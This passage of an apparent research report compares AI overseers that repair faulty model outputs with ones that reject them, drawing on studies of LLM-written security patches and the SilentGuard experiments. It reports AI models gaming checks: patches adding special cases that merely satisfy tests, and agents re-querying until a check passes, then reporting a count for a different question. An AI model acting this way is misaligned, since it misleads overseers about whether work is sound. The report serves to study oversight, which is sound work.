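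The model's success varied with the type of weakness. It fixed 45% of infinite loops and 40% of cases where a program loads external files named in an XML document. It fixed none of the 40 input-validation cases, although 95% of those patches compiled. A loop usually needs a sensible stopping condition, but validating input requires knowing what the application should accept. Patches for permission faults were the most misleading, with 7 of 20 passing the project's tests but leaving the code exploitable.

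Al-Maamari also concludes that revising a failed patch is unlikely to help, because almost no patches came close to success. However, the scoring could detect few near misses. Half the score depends on the exploit test, which a patch either passes or fails, so a patch one character away from blocking the exploit gets the same zero for security as one that does nothing.

### Is a partial fix worse than none?

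Le and colleagues argue that a patch that blocks the proof-of-concept exploit but damages part of the feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives people false assurance and hides the remaining vulnerability. This is a strong claim, since it implies that the patch has no advantage over leaving the program alone.

The paper's PHP example does not fit this pattern well. The defensive patch for `range()` prevents the unsafe memory access, so it hides no remaining vulnerability. It also rejects some legitimate calls, but the programmers who make them get an error message and can report it. If outsiders could trigger the crash on a public website, the site's operators would probably prefer the patch.

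Partial protection also had value in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes its history. An attacker could name a file `../escape.txt` inside an archive, and the library would write it outside the intended folder. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each file's full path begins with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack and its longer variants. But the check compared characters rather than whole folder names, so if the intended folder was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passed. The maintainers fixed this in 2025.

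For nine years, an attacker could write only to folders whose names began with the intended folder's name. Users were better off with the incomplete fix, because without it an attacker could have written to any folder the program had access to. The long delay also supports Le and colleagues' concern, because people have less reason to examine a vulnerability they believe is fixed.

Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how well patches written by an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 protected against 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java code. They wrote several exploits for many of the vulnerabilities and did not show them to the agent. Patches written in a single pass blocked on average 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers also had exploits that still worked after the official fix.

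An attacker needs only one route that a patch leaves open. In a system called P2Patch, one agent writes a patch that blocks a first exploit, and another agent then attacks the patched program. The attacking agent found a new working exploit in 41% of runs. With three other models (GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6-luna), the figure ranged from 31% to 47%. Some of these exploits may be close variants of the first, so the number of distinct attacks could be lower. The whole process cost about $2 per vulnerability with Claude Haiku 4.5. A partial patch therefore protects well against people who reuse a published exploit, but poorly against anyone who spends a few dollars looking for a variation.

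P2Patch returns each new exploit to the patching agent, which has to block it as well. Giving the agent a first working exploit to block raised the average share of blocked attacks from 78.1% to 80.9%, and the later rounds raised it to 84.7%. Further rounds can therefore help when each one supplies a new attack.

Le and colleagues' argument is strongest for cases like mruby, where the patch removes a visible crash but leaves wrong answers behind. Even there, the false assurance comes from treating the bug as closed. Al-Maamari notes that plausible patches can serve as temporary mitigations. An overseer could release the check in the virtual machine temporarily and keep the bug report open, so someone still looks for the fault in the compiler. Labelling the nDPI patch as temporary would help less, because users would still lose the deleted feature.

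An incomplete repair is much harder to justify for newly written code than for software that people already depend on. If software in use isn't fixed, a known vulnerability stays open to attack, so blocking some of the attacks is usually an improvement. An overseer that inspects new code can withhold it instead of repairing it.

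## What happens when the diagnosis behind a repair is wrong

An overseer can withhold a piece of code knowing only that something is wrong with it, but to repair the code it also has to know what is wrong and what the user wanted. Suppose an AI assistant writes two functions for an online shop. One prints "free delivery from €50", and the other charges for delivery on an order of exactly €50. The functions contradict each other, so an overseer can confidently reject the pair without knowing which one is mistaken. If it repairs them instead, it has to choose which one to change, and the right choice depends on the shop's delivery policy, which may not appear in either function.

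Repairs seem to be less secure when information about intent is missing. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025) examined patches that models and agents wrote for the problem reports in SWE-bench. The patches were more likely to contain vulnerabilities when the report lacked code snippets or details of the expected behaviour and how to reproduce the problem. This is a correlation, and vague reports may also describe harder problems.

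### Misplaced causes in program repair

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair 832 Java bugs from Defects4J. Each model received the functions that the developers had changed to fix the bug, in most settings along with tests, but could not run code. Two of the researchers compared 812 sampled repairs with the developers' fixes and classed 72.7% as hallucinations, a term used broadly here for any patch that does not compile, fails a test, or passes the tests without doing what the developers intended.

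| Error | Repairs | Share of the faulty repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a part of the program that did not cause the bug | 271 | 45.9% |
| Changed the relevant statements but chose the wrong kind of fix | 109 | 18.5% |
| Used a method, variable or other name that does not exist | 65 | 11.0% |
| Fixed only some of the places or cases that needed it | 52 | 8.8% |
| Wrote a condition that was too broad, too strict or otherwise wrong | 20 | 3.4% |
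| Called an existing function in the wrong way | 15 | 2.5% |
| Added conditions or special cases that the fix did not need | 14 | 2.4% |
| Broke the syntax or structure of the code | 14 | 2.4% |
| Added a special case that merely satisfies the tests | 12 | 2.0% |
| Left out an import or dependency | 11 | 1.9% |
| Other | 7 | 1.2% |

The models edited the wrong place in nearly half of the faulty repairs, even though they had started with the functions that contained the fault. An overseer that has to search a whole program has more wrong places to choose from, though it may also be able to run the code, which would help. The counts are somewhat rough because some sampled cases share a patch and because a repair can differ from the developers' fix and still be sound.

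One bug in the sample, from a charting library, concerns a method that should return a copy of a series of data points. The faulty version did this by copying a range of items:

```java
clone = createCopy(0, getItemCount() - 1);
```

The method clones a series by calling `createCopy` on a range of items. If the series is empty, the range is 0 to −1 and the call fails. Claude diagnosed a missing special case, so it made the method call `createCopy` only when the series had at least one item. The developers had concluded that the method should not copy a range at all, and they replaced the call with Java's standard cloning operation and a separate copy of the data. Claude's patch passes every test because cloning an empty series succeeds with either fix. About 16% of the faulty repairs in the sample passed all the tests, as this one did.

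Cai and colleagues also measured how well the models understood the bugs by asking which of a program's tests each bug caused to fail. The models named exactly the right set for between 23.0% and 40.9% of bugs. They tended to answer better when their repairs passed the tests, but some models repaired a bug they had described wrongly, and others failed to repair a bug they had described correctly.

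The tests the models wrote had similar problems. Of 185 faulty tests the researchers examined, 46 left out a condition needed to trigger the bug, so they would have passed on the unrepaired program. Another 9 passed on the model's patch but failed on the developers' fix, because the model had built the same mistake into both the patch and the test.

Repairs were better when the model had more evidence about the failure. GPT-5 produced a plausible patch for 26.3% of bugs when it saw only the functions, and for 55.9% when it also saw the failing tests and had to predict which lines they would execute. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the tests from the effect of the extra reasoning, because it added both at once.

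Finding the cause was also the main obstacle in an earlier study of security flaws. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models the vulnerable files of Python projects and asked them to find and fix the flaw. The best model fixed 5 of 23. Models commonly misidentified the flaw's location in 60% to 78% of attempts. Those models are now old, but the misplaced patches in PatchBench suggest newer agents still have this weakness.

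### Patches written from good and bad advice

An overseer's diagnosis often becomes another model's instructions. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026), a study from the password and access management company 1Password, tested what happens when such instructions are wrong. It used six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming library Spring AI and Google's coding tool Gemini CLI. The researchers chose flaws whose official fix involved several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

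Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each vulnerability with nine prompts that varied in style and in how accurately they described the cause and the remedy. The agents worked under three conditions: a single attempt, revision with the help of a validator, and free exploration. Each combination produced 20 patches, for a total of 6,480. The researchers removed 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix. They had both models grade the remaining 6,080 and averaged the grades.

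According to 1Password, the outcomes were as follows:

- 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes, which closed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% closed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. When the prompts contained only vetted, correct information, 31% of patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% when the prompts were wrong about the cause or the remedy. Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of the study, reports a much larger drop from the same paper in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, from 65.0% to 15.2%, perhaps because the article compares a different set of prompts or outcomes. Both sets of figures show that bad advice did serious damage, but they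 differ on how much good advice helps. If the figure is 31%, more than two-thirds of patches fell short even with a correct diagnosis, so something besides misinformation must have caused most of the failures.

Some patches that counted as fixes also addressed the wrong cause. Spring AI passed user input to an expression evaluator that an attacker could use to run their own code. Both models often tried to keep malicious text from reaching the evaluator by neutralizing selected characters in the input. An attacker may find an input that this filter misses, so a sound fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that closed a vulnerability were fragile in this way. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly.

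Regeneration carries the same risk whenever the overseer passes its diagnosis to the model. An overseer can reduce the risk by reporting the failure it observed separately from its guess about the cause. For example, "the program crashed on this input" is still useful to the model even if "the index was too large" is wrong.

### The dispute over the 26%

In September 2026, the security consultancy Trail of Bits published a rebuttal, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. It objected that two of the prompts, which account for 22% of the data, prescribed the wrong fix. In 36% of the trials, the agents could not build or run code. The researchers had picked six difficult vulnerabilities with clean-fix rates ranging from 3% to 60%, so the average also depends heavily on which ones they picked. Neither model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

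The misleading prompts explain only a little of the low average. If their success rate was the 15% that 1Password reports for wrong information, the other prompts must have averaged about 29%. The ban on testing may matter more, but the published summaries do not give a clean-fix rate for prompts without the ban.

Trail of Bits reanalysed the trials in which agents could run code and were not told to apply the wrong fix, and found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the task. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking one exploit does not establish a complete repair, but every complete repair must block it, so 86% is an upper bound on the share of complete repairs in those trials. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the figure "far too generous". On PatchBench, Codex stopped 97% of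 the original crashes but solved 59% of the tasks, which suggests how far the true share could fall below such a bound.

Part of the gap in 1Password's data may come from the instructions. Agents that had the exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders also considered routes that the exploit did not use. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and still fail.

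The grading also has problems, because the models under test graded their own and each other's patches. On the cases that people also reviewed, a model's grade for its own patch matched the human grade 65.9% of the time, with five possible grades. The two models graded 36.8% of the patches differently.

Correcting these errors could move the 26% in either direction. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ treated an intended change in behaviour as a fault, which made the models look worse than they were. For Linux, the official fix that the graders used as their reference contained an off-by-one error. The models repeated the error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. According to flyingpenguin, the study reported that 4.5% of all patches introduced a new vulnerability, and counting the missed Linux cases would raise this to about 8%. For Chrome, the graders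 accepted many patches that only moved the flaw to another function.

Ottenheimer calls the report disinformation, although the researchers' own paper reports the grading failures. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) criticizes the paper's scholarship, faulting it for claiming that there is very little prior work on the subject and for citing only 19 sources, most of them corporate blog posts. This complaint is fair, but it has little bearing on the numbers.

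1Password replies that it modelled constraints developers plausibly face, including default settings, limited budgets and wrong information about the cause. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and it has released all the patches and its software for others to check. It says stronger verification is the next thing to test. The reply is partly reasonable, because automated overseers do work from doubtful diagnoses and some cannot run the code they inspect. But the 26% is still a poor measure of what a well-equipped agent can do with an average vulnerability, and Wheeler notes that news summaries often omitted the restriction to complex ones. The comparison between right and wrong advice is more reliable because the same graders judged both groups, and even Ottenheimer accepts it.

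Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. 1Password launched its research lab with this study and displays the results on a page that also promotes its products. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a programme in which its engineers direct agents that write security patches for open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed patches in the first week. 1Password's paper criticized one of the programme's patches, and Trail of Bits concedes the criticism was correct. Hussain once worked for Trail of Bits and points out that all three of the paper's authors did too.

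### How often people's own fixes are incomplete

Ottenheimer also objected that the study had no human baseline. Without one, a failure rate of 54% could mean that the models are careless or that the vulnerabilities are hard for anyone.

Maintainers sometimes release incomplete fixes. PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files, had a vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2020-1747. After the maintainers' first fix, attackers could still use the library to run their own code, which led to a second entry, CVE-2020-14343. Wang and colleagues mention similar cases in the image library Pillow and the web framework Django. These examples do not show how often fixes are incomplete.

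In its consulting work, Trail of Bits reports vulnerabilities to clients and later checks their fixes. Of 2,265 first fixes submitted between 2024 and 2026, 283 (12.5%) did not fully resolve the reported issue. The true rate may be higher, because some clients corrected a bad fix after an informal conversation and before the formal review.

The developers in this sample maintained the software, so they knew what it was for, and a specialist's detailed report gave them a good diagnosis. They also knew that somebody would check their work, but they still got 12.5% of the fixes wrong. An overseer rarely has a good diagnosis or knows what the program is for. The 12.5% can't be compared directly with 1Password's 53.9%, because the clients' vulnerabilities were not selected for difficulty and 1Password's figure also includes patches that introduced new flaws.

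The patch that 1Password criticized allows a closer comparison, though only for one bug. The web server freenginx can run small programs written in Perl. A Perl program could hand the server a callback, a function to run later, and Perl could then destroy the callback before the server used it. An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that kept the callback alive. The maintainer rejected it and wrote another patch, which also kept the callback alive.

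Both patches introduced the same crash. When a request timed out, the server made it unusable before releasing the callback. Releasing the callback could run Perl code that relied on the unusable request, which crashed the server process. The agent and the maintainer had both understood the original fault, but neither had traced how the change would affect the clean-up of an abandoned request. The maintainer's fix was still better because it covered all three vulnerable code paths, while the agent's missed one.

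### What it takes to check a patch

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that confidently judging a patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. They conclude that people who audit models' patches for complex vulnerabilities would spend most of their time rejecting unnecessary code.

A simple calculation shows when this would make generated patches a waste of effort. Let w be the cost of writing a correct patch by hand, c the cost of checking one generated patch, and p the share of generated patches that are good. A reviewer who checks patches until one is good will check 1/p of them on average, so reviewing is cheaper than writing only if

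c / p < w, or c < pw

At 1Password's average success rate of 26%, generating patches saves money only if checking one costs at most about a quarter as much as writing one by hand. For the vulnerability with a 60% success rate, checking can cost up to 60% as much, and for the one with a 3% rate, almost no check is cheap enough. The cost of generating patches hardly affects these limits. 1Password paid $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, excluding the cost of confirming that a patch is complete.

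The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the reviewer starts over with each patch. A reviewer who has worked out how a vulnerability arises can judge the second patch faster than the first and can often correct a patch that is nearly right.

Accepting a patch also requires much more understanding of the fault than rejecting one. A single input that still triggers the fault is enough to reject a patch, and a program can find that input without anyone understanding the cause. To accept the patch, the reviewer has to be satisfied that it works on inputs nobody tried and has no harmful side effects elsewhere, as the freenginx crash illustrates. 1Password's study fits this view. Models agreed with human reviewers in 87.7% of cases on whether a patch had fixed the original flaw, but in only 70.5% on whether it had introduced new ones.

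The claim probably fails for many vulnerabilities. Wheeler points out that the fix is often confined to one line or a few adjacent ones, which a reviewer can understand quickly. Maintainers also know their software already, so they do not have to learn it again for each patch. By mid-September 2026, maintainers had decided on 186 patches from the programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. They merged 126, and in 91 of those they accepted the security fix as proposed. Of the 60 they did not merge, they rejected only 4 on explicitly technical grounds. Most of the rest had been superseded by other work or conflicted with a project's policies.

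Trail of Bits' engineers had already checked and passed those patches, and the cost of repair should include their time. But 33 of the merged patches still needed changes that affected security. Trail of Bits then searched about 33,500 later commits (recorded code changes) for signs of problems and found at least 15 bugs that its patches had introduced, none of them an exploitable vulnerability. For example, the engineers and the maintainers both approved a patch to the encryption library go-jose that stopped a crash but exposed a gap in the library's checks. The library then accepted encrypted messages whose key length didn't match the stated algorithm.

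Anthropic, whose model 1Password tested, commented that patches are being generated faster than they can be verified. It recommends verifying patches by running them as well as reading them, and having experts in the software do the final review. Trail of Bits has published similar instructions for agents. The agent must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and it must treat a broken test run as inconclusive. It must also test at least one other route to the same failure, derived from the root cause. This last test depends on a correct diagnosis. An agent that blames the wrong part of the program will look for other routes in the wrong place and conclude that its patch blocks them all.

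## Repair and rejection compared on the same faults

Rejection has drawbacks too, so high error rates among repairs don't show that an overseer should reject instead. A fair comparison tests both kinds of overseer on the same faults. Dip and colleagues ran one with the web services described earlier, which return wrong counts. Their overseer, SilentGuard, withholds a suspect count. They also built a version, auto-repair, that tries to replace it with a correct one.

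### How the overseers detect a wrong count

The tests use a catalogue of 400 invented laboratory records. An AI agent has to find out how many records meet two or three conditions, such as "passed quality control" and "tumor sample". It asks a web service that returns only a number, so the agent can't inspect the records. The researchers built faults into the service that recur on every call and produce no error message.

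SilentGuard and auto-repair use the same check. After the agent's query, the overseer sends queries of its own and tests whether the counts add up. For two conditions A and B, where N is the number the service returns, a working service satisfies

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 300 records passed quality control and 90 of those are tumor samples. A working service returns 90, 210 and 300, and the first two add up to the third. A service that ignores the tumor condition returns 300 all three times, so the check fails. The overseer repeats the test for every condition, which takes two extra queries per condition.

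A failed check proves that the service mishandled at least one query, but the agent's count may still be right. If the service ignores the word "not", it returns 90 both for tumor samples and for samples that are not tumors. The check then fails even though 90 is the correct count of tumor samples.

The check also misses faults that distort all the counts consistently. If the service counts "tumor-adjacent" samples as tumor samples, it leaves them out of the "not tumor" count, and the counts still add up.

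### Withholding a count and replacing it

When a count fails the check, SilentGuard resends the query once in case the fault was temporary. If the count fails again, SilentGuard removes it from the response and tells the agent to ask in a different way or to answer that the count cannot be determined. If the agent's final answer gives a count that has not passed the check, SilentGuard refuses it twice and then answers "cannot be determined" itself.

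Hiding the failed count mattered. In a variant that refused unchecked answers but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count even though it answered a different question. This accounted for 130 of the variant's 266 wrong answers. Repair tools that search for a passing patch have the same problem.

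Auto-repair recounts the records by other routes. If one of those routes passes its own check, auto-repair releases the new count, marked as verified. Otherwise, it withholds the count.

The researchers first compared the methods on six fault types they had in mind when they designed the methods. In one, the service drops the last condition, and in another it never reports more than five records. The figures are averages over seven open models.

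| Overseer | Correct | Wrong | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 74.0% | 9.6% |
| SilentGuard | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.8% |
| Auto-repair | 57.3% | 3.0% | 39.7% |

Auto-repair is the better choice here for almost any user. It counted correctly in more than half of the runs, and its rate of wrong answers was only 1.3 percentage points higher than SilentGuard's.

### Six faults the designers had not planned for

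Dip and colleagues then froze the design, wrote six new fault types and ran each on 36 counting tasks. No AI agent took part, so the results depend only on the overseers.

| Overseer | Correct | Wrong | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Auto-repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

The check flagged 122 of the 216 counts. Both overseers released the other 94 unchanged, and 53 of those were wrong. One fault type made the service match word stems instead of whole words, which made 32 counts wrong without ever failing the check. Another, in the handling of "not", changed no answers.

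The difference between the overseers therefore comes entirely from the 122 flagged counts, which involve four fault types.

| Fault | Flagged | Already correct | Correct after repair | Wrong after repair | Withheld by auto-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the database does not respond | 36 | 16 | 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Records with several tags count more than once | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| The service skips records that tie in the sort order | 36 | 27 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
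| The index has lost some entries | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 38 | 49 | 35 |

When the service skipped tied records, auto-repair corrected all 9 wrong counts and kept the other 27 right, while SilentGuard withheld all 36. When part of the database didn't respond, auto-repair reduced the number of correct counts from 16 to 2 out of 36, so it spoiled at least 14 correct answers. It also released wrong counts for all 15 flagged cases of double counting.

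In total, auto-repair released 87 repaired counts, of which 38 were right; 43 would have been right without the repairs. Auto-repair still produced fewer wrong answers than having no overseer, but only because it withheld the 35 counts from the damaged index, all of which were wrong.

The 49 wrong repairs also carried the label "verified", so a user could not tell them from the correct ones. Dip and colleagues conclude that a wrong answer with this label is worse than no answer. The label does make the mistake more harmful, because it gives the user a reason not to check.

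SilentGuard's caution also had a drawback, because 43 of the 122 counts it withheld were right. The totals depend heavily on which faults the researchers happened to write. Only three fault types produced any repaired counts, and auto-repair got every count right on one of them and almost every count wrong on the other two.

Repair did better when the answer was a list of records. In this case, auto-repair can check each record against the conditions and delete any that don't meet them, but it cannot restore a record that the service never returned. On five new fault types, it gave correct lists in 37.5% of runs and wrong ones in 16.9%, compared with 7.1% and 11.5% for SilentGuard. Agents with no overseer gave more correct lists (56.7%) but also far more wrong ones (37.8%).

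Training a model to make the repairs itself didn't prevent wrong answers on new types of fault. Dip and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Phi-4-mini, on one fault type and showed them the result of the check. One copy learned to decline to answer and another to repair the count. Neither gave wrong answers on the fault type used in training, but on five other types, the copy that declined was wrong 6.7% of the time and the copy that repaired was wrong 45.3%.

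### When repair is worth the risk

Whether an overseer should repair depends on how likely the repair is to be right and on what each outcome costs. The rule below and the figures that apply it are this report's own arithmetic. Let

- p be the chance that a repair which passed its check is correct,
- V the value of a correct output,
- L the loss from a wrong one,
- R the cost of rejection, such as delay or a reviewer's time.

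Having no output counts as zero before any such costs, so R does not include the missed value V. On average, repair yields pV − (1 − p)L and rejection yields −R. Repair is better when

pV − (1 − p)L > −R

which rearranges to

p > (L − R) / (V + L)

The experiments give estimates of p. Auto-repair produced more correct answers and more wrong answers than SilentGuard, and p is roughly the share of those additional answers that were correct. The table includes a second set of counting tasks, which used a shop's order records.

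| Task and faults | Additional correct answers | Additional wrong answers | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory counts, planned faults | 54.9 points | 1.3 points | 98% |
| Shop counts, planned faults | 23.4 points | 4.0 points | 85% |
| Lists, planned faults | 26.8 points | 5.5 points | 83% |
| Lists, new faults | 30.4 points | 5.4 points | 85% |
| Laboratory counts, new faults | 17.6 points | 22.7 points | 44% |

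Suppose a researcher wants a rough count before deciding whether to plan a study. A correct count is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −10 because it wastes some effort, and a withheld one is worth −2 because the researcher has to look elsewhere. Repair is better if p exceeds (10 − 2) / (10 + 10), or 40%. All five estimates exceed 40%, though the last only barely.

Now suppose the count will go into a published paper. A correct count still scores 10, but a wrong one scores −100 and a withheld one scores −5. The threshold for repair rises to (100 − 5) / (10 + 100), or 86%. Only repairs of planned faults in the laboratory counts clearly exceed it. For new faults in those counts, the 87 repairs would score −4,520 in total, while withholding the same answers would score −435.

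Dip and colleagues made a similar calculation in which a withheld answer carries no penalty. On the planned counting faults, SilentGuard scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 43.6 times the value of a correct one. On the new counting faults, the penalty only has to be 0.8 times the value of a correct answer.

The rule is hard to apply because an overseer usually doesn't know which kind of fault it faces. If p is 98% for planned faults and 44% for new ones, the average falls below the 86% threshold once about a fifth of the repairs involve new faults. Designers who estimate p from the faults they tested will therefore tend to build overseers that repair too often. The rule also treats faults as errors, but a flagged fault may be deliberate, and passing a check is weaker evidence that an output is sound if the output was designed to pass.

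### Repairing failures that produce an error

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) reports much better results for a program that supervises an AI agent's use of tools. When a step fails, the program classifies the failure and chooses a matching response. It can retry after a timeout, correct arguments that a tool rejected, switch to another tool or replace outdated documents. A verifier then checks the result, and a budget limits the number of attempts. Some of these responses are regeneration rather than repair.

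Babu and Agrawal tested the program on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools and seven kinds of fault. It completed 98.8% of task runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retrying, 93.8% for discarding the failed attempt and making a new plan, and 70.1% for a fixed workflow that stopped when a fault interrupted it. None of the methods returned a wrong result unnoticed in this test, so stopping left about 30% of runs unfinished without preventing more unnoticed errors than the other methods did.

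Matching the response to the failure accounted for part of the gain. In runs with a nonzero fault rate, success fell from 99.3% to 95.7% when the researchers removed the step that classifies failures. The program's advantage over retrying was larger when it could make only one recovery attempt, with 94.0% of runs completed compared with 85.3% for retrying.

Removing the verifier made no difference to success in these runs, because the faults usually produced an error that the program could detect without it. In a separate test, the tools returned plausible but wrong outputs with no error. The program completed every task with the verifier, but without it, 17.6% of its outputs were wrong and went unnoticed. The four methods that never had a verifier had similar rates, from 13.2% to 15.5%. The small differences among the unverified methods may be due to chance, since the random seed that placed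 the faults depended partly on the method.

The perfect score with the verifier may be due in large part to the test's design. Babu and Agrawal defined a wrong output as one that violates the task's success criterion, and a verifier that applied the same criterion could hardly miss one. They caution that the result does not apply to every silent failure. When a live model chose the tools, the program completed 30 of 30 runs with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it.

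The researchers also chose the program's responses for the same kinds of fault that they injected. The 98.8% can therefore be compared with auto-repair's results on planned faults, but unlike Dip and colleagues, the researchers did not test new ones. Their study is still a good argument for automatic recovery when a failure is visible, the right response is known and the action is safe to repeat.

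Repeating an action can be unsafe. Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger checks, and possibly human confirmation, for purchases, account changes and messages to outsiders. On a set of multi-step tasks, Dip and colleagues tested a method that sent every call twice. It recovered well from temporary faults, but it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

### What rejection costs

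The effect of rejection on task success depends partly on whether the overseer gives a reason the agent can use. Dip and colleagues also tested agents on nine real public services, with documentation that gave one search filter the wrong name. The services ignored the unknown filter and returned counts that were far too high. SilentGuard rejected such queries before they ran and listed the permitted names, so the agents could often correct their own queries. The share of correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

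When the documentation gave the wrong date format instead, SilentGuard could detect that the filter had no effect but could not identify a fix. Only 2.9% of answers were correct, and 77.1% were "cannot be determined".

Rejection does more harm when the faulty software is already in use, which can justify a fairly unreliable repair. Of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash on PatchBench, 61% also passed the later checks. If a correct repair gains 10 (V) and a faulty one loses 100 (L), a 61% chance of a correct repair (p) favours repair only if rejection loses more than about 33 (R).

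Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI models to search software for vulnerabilities, has a large backlog of unfixed findings. According to an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the project had 37,966 findings by 2 November 2026. Of these, 4,866 were with the software's maintainers and 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the project added 11,813 findings in about two months, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

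These figures make the repair rate look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 fixes for 5,087 reported findings, or about 12%. That higher count includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. Anthropic also warns that patches lag behind discoveries because they take a long time to create.

Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer, so a shortage of fixes cannot explain the whole backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives limited manual review as another reason. By October, the company had found more than 29,000 candidates but manually reviewed only about 6,000. Automatic repair would not remove this bottleneck, because someone would still have to confirm that each flaw was real.

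Many of the reports were also mistaken. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, assessed 25 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other 6 described low-severity ones. An overseer that repaired all 25 would have made 19 needless changes to working software. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so leaving an average flaw unfixed for a while may do less harm than the size of the backlog suggests. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the comparison, but Cornelißen confirmed its basic counts.

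Maintainers nevertheless have good reason to want fixes. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the details. A Microsoft model searched for flaws, GitHub staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw and worked out a specific remedy. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release.

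A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the trial, said the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended on the maintainers' limited time. A maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand a security report. At that rate, the 4,866 reports from Project Glasswing would take roughly 2,400 to 4,900 hours to read.

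Maintainers fixed 56% of the flaws in the GitHub trial and about 12% of those reported by Anthropic, but the proposed fixes may not be the main cause of the difference. The trial was small, and all six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund. Anthropic's scanner also includes proposed fixes in its reports, as Gooding (2026) notes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. Neil (2026), a maintainer, includes AI-written fixes in the complaint *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*.

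Careful checking may explain more of the difference. Microsoft's researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks before contacting the maintainers. Cornelißen's own scanning project also checks every finding and supplies evidence that maintainers can follow. It reports that 80% of its 120 findings have been fixed.

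## How silent repair hides failures and how records can expose them

A successful repair spares the user a failure, but the people who run the system may not learn that anything failed. Because a repair, unlike a rejection, leaves no output missing, they can learn of the fault only from a record that the overseer's designers chose to keep.

### The evidence that a repair removes

If an overseer adds the missing bounds check to the array function and saves the result over the assistant's draft, nobody can check later whether the flag was right or whether the edit changed anything else.

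The status can also hide the fault. In Guardrails AI, for example, repaired text gets the same "passed" status as text that never had a fault.

Many companies investigate only after a crash, a failed job or a complaint. A repair can prevent all three, so the fault never enters the incident count and nobody looks for its cause. An incomplete repair can have the same effect, as when the agent's patch for mruby removed a crash but mruby still produced wrong answers.

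When an overseer repairs outputs before release, the error rate of the released outputs depends on both the model and the overseer, so the model can get much worse while the rate hardly changes.

### A model that gets worse unnoticed

Suppose a coding assistant writes 10,000 functions a week, of which 5% are faulty. The overseer catches 95% of the faulty functions and repairs those correctly. It also flags 1% of the sound functions by mistake, and for simplicity we assume it breaks every sound function it flags. Then an update doubles the assistant's error rate to 10%.

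| Functions per week | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty when the assistant wrote them | 500 | 1,000 |
| Faulty, and repaired by the overseer | 475 | 950 |
| Faulty, and missed by the overseer | 25 | 50 |
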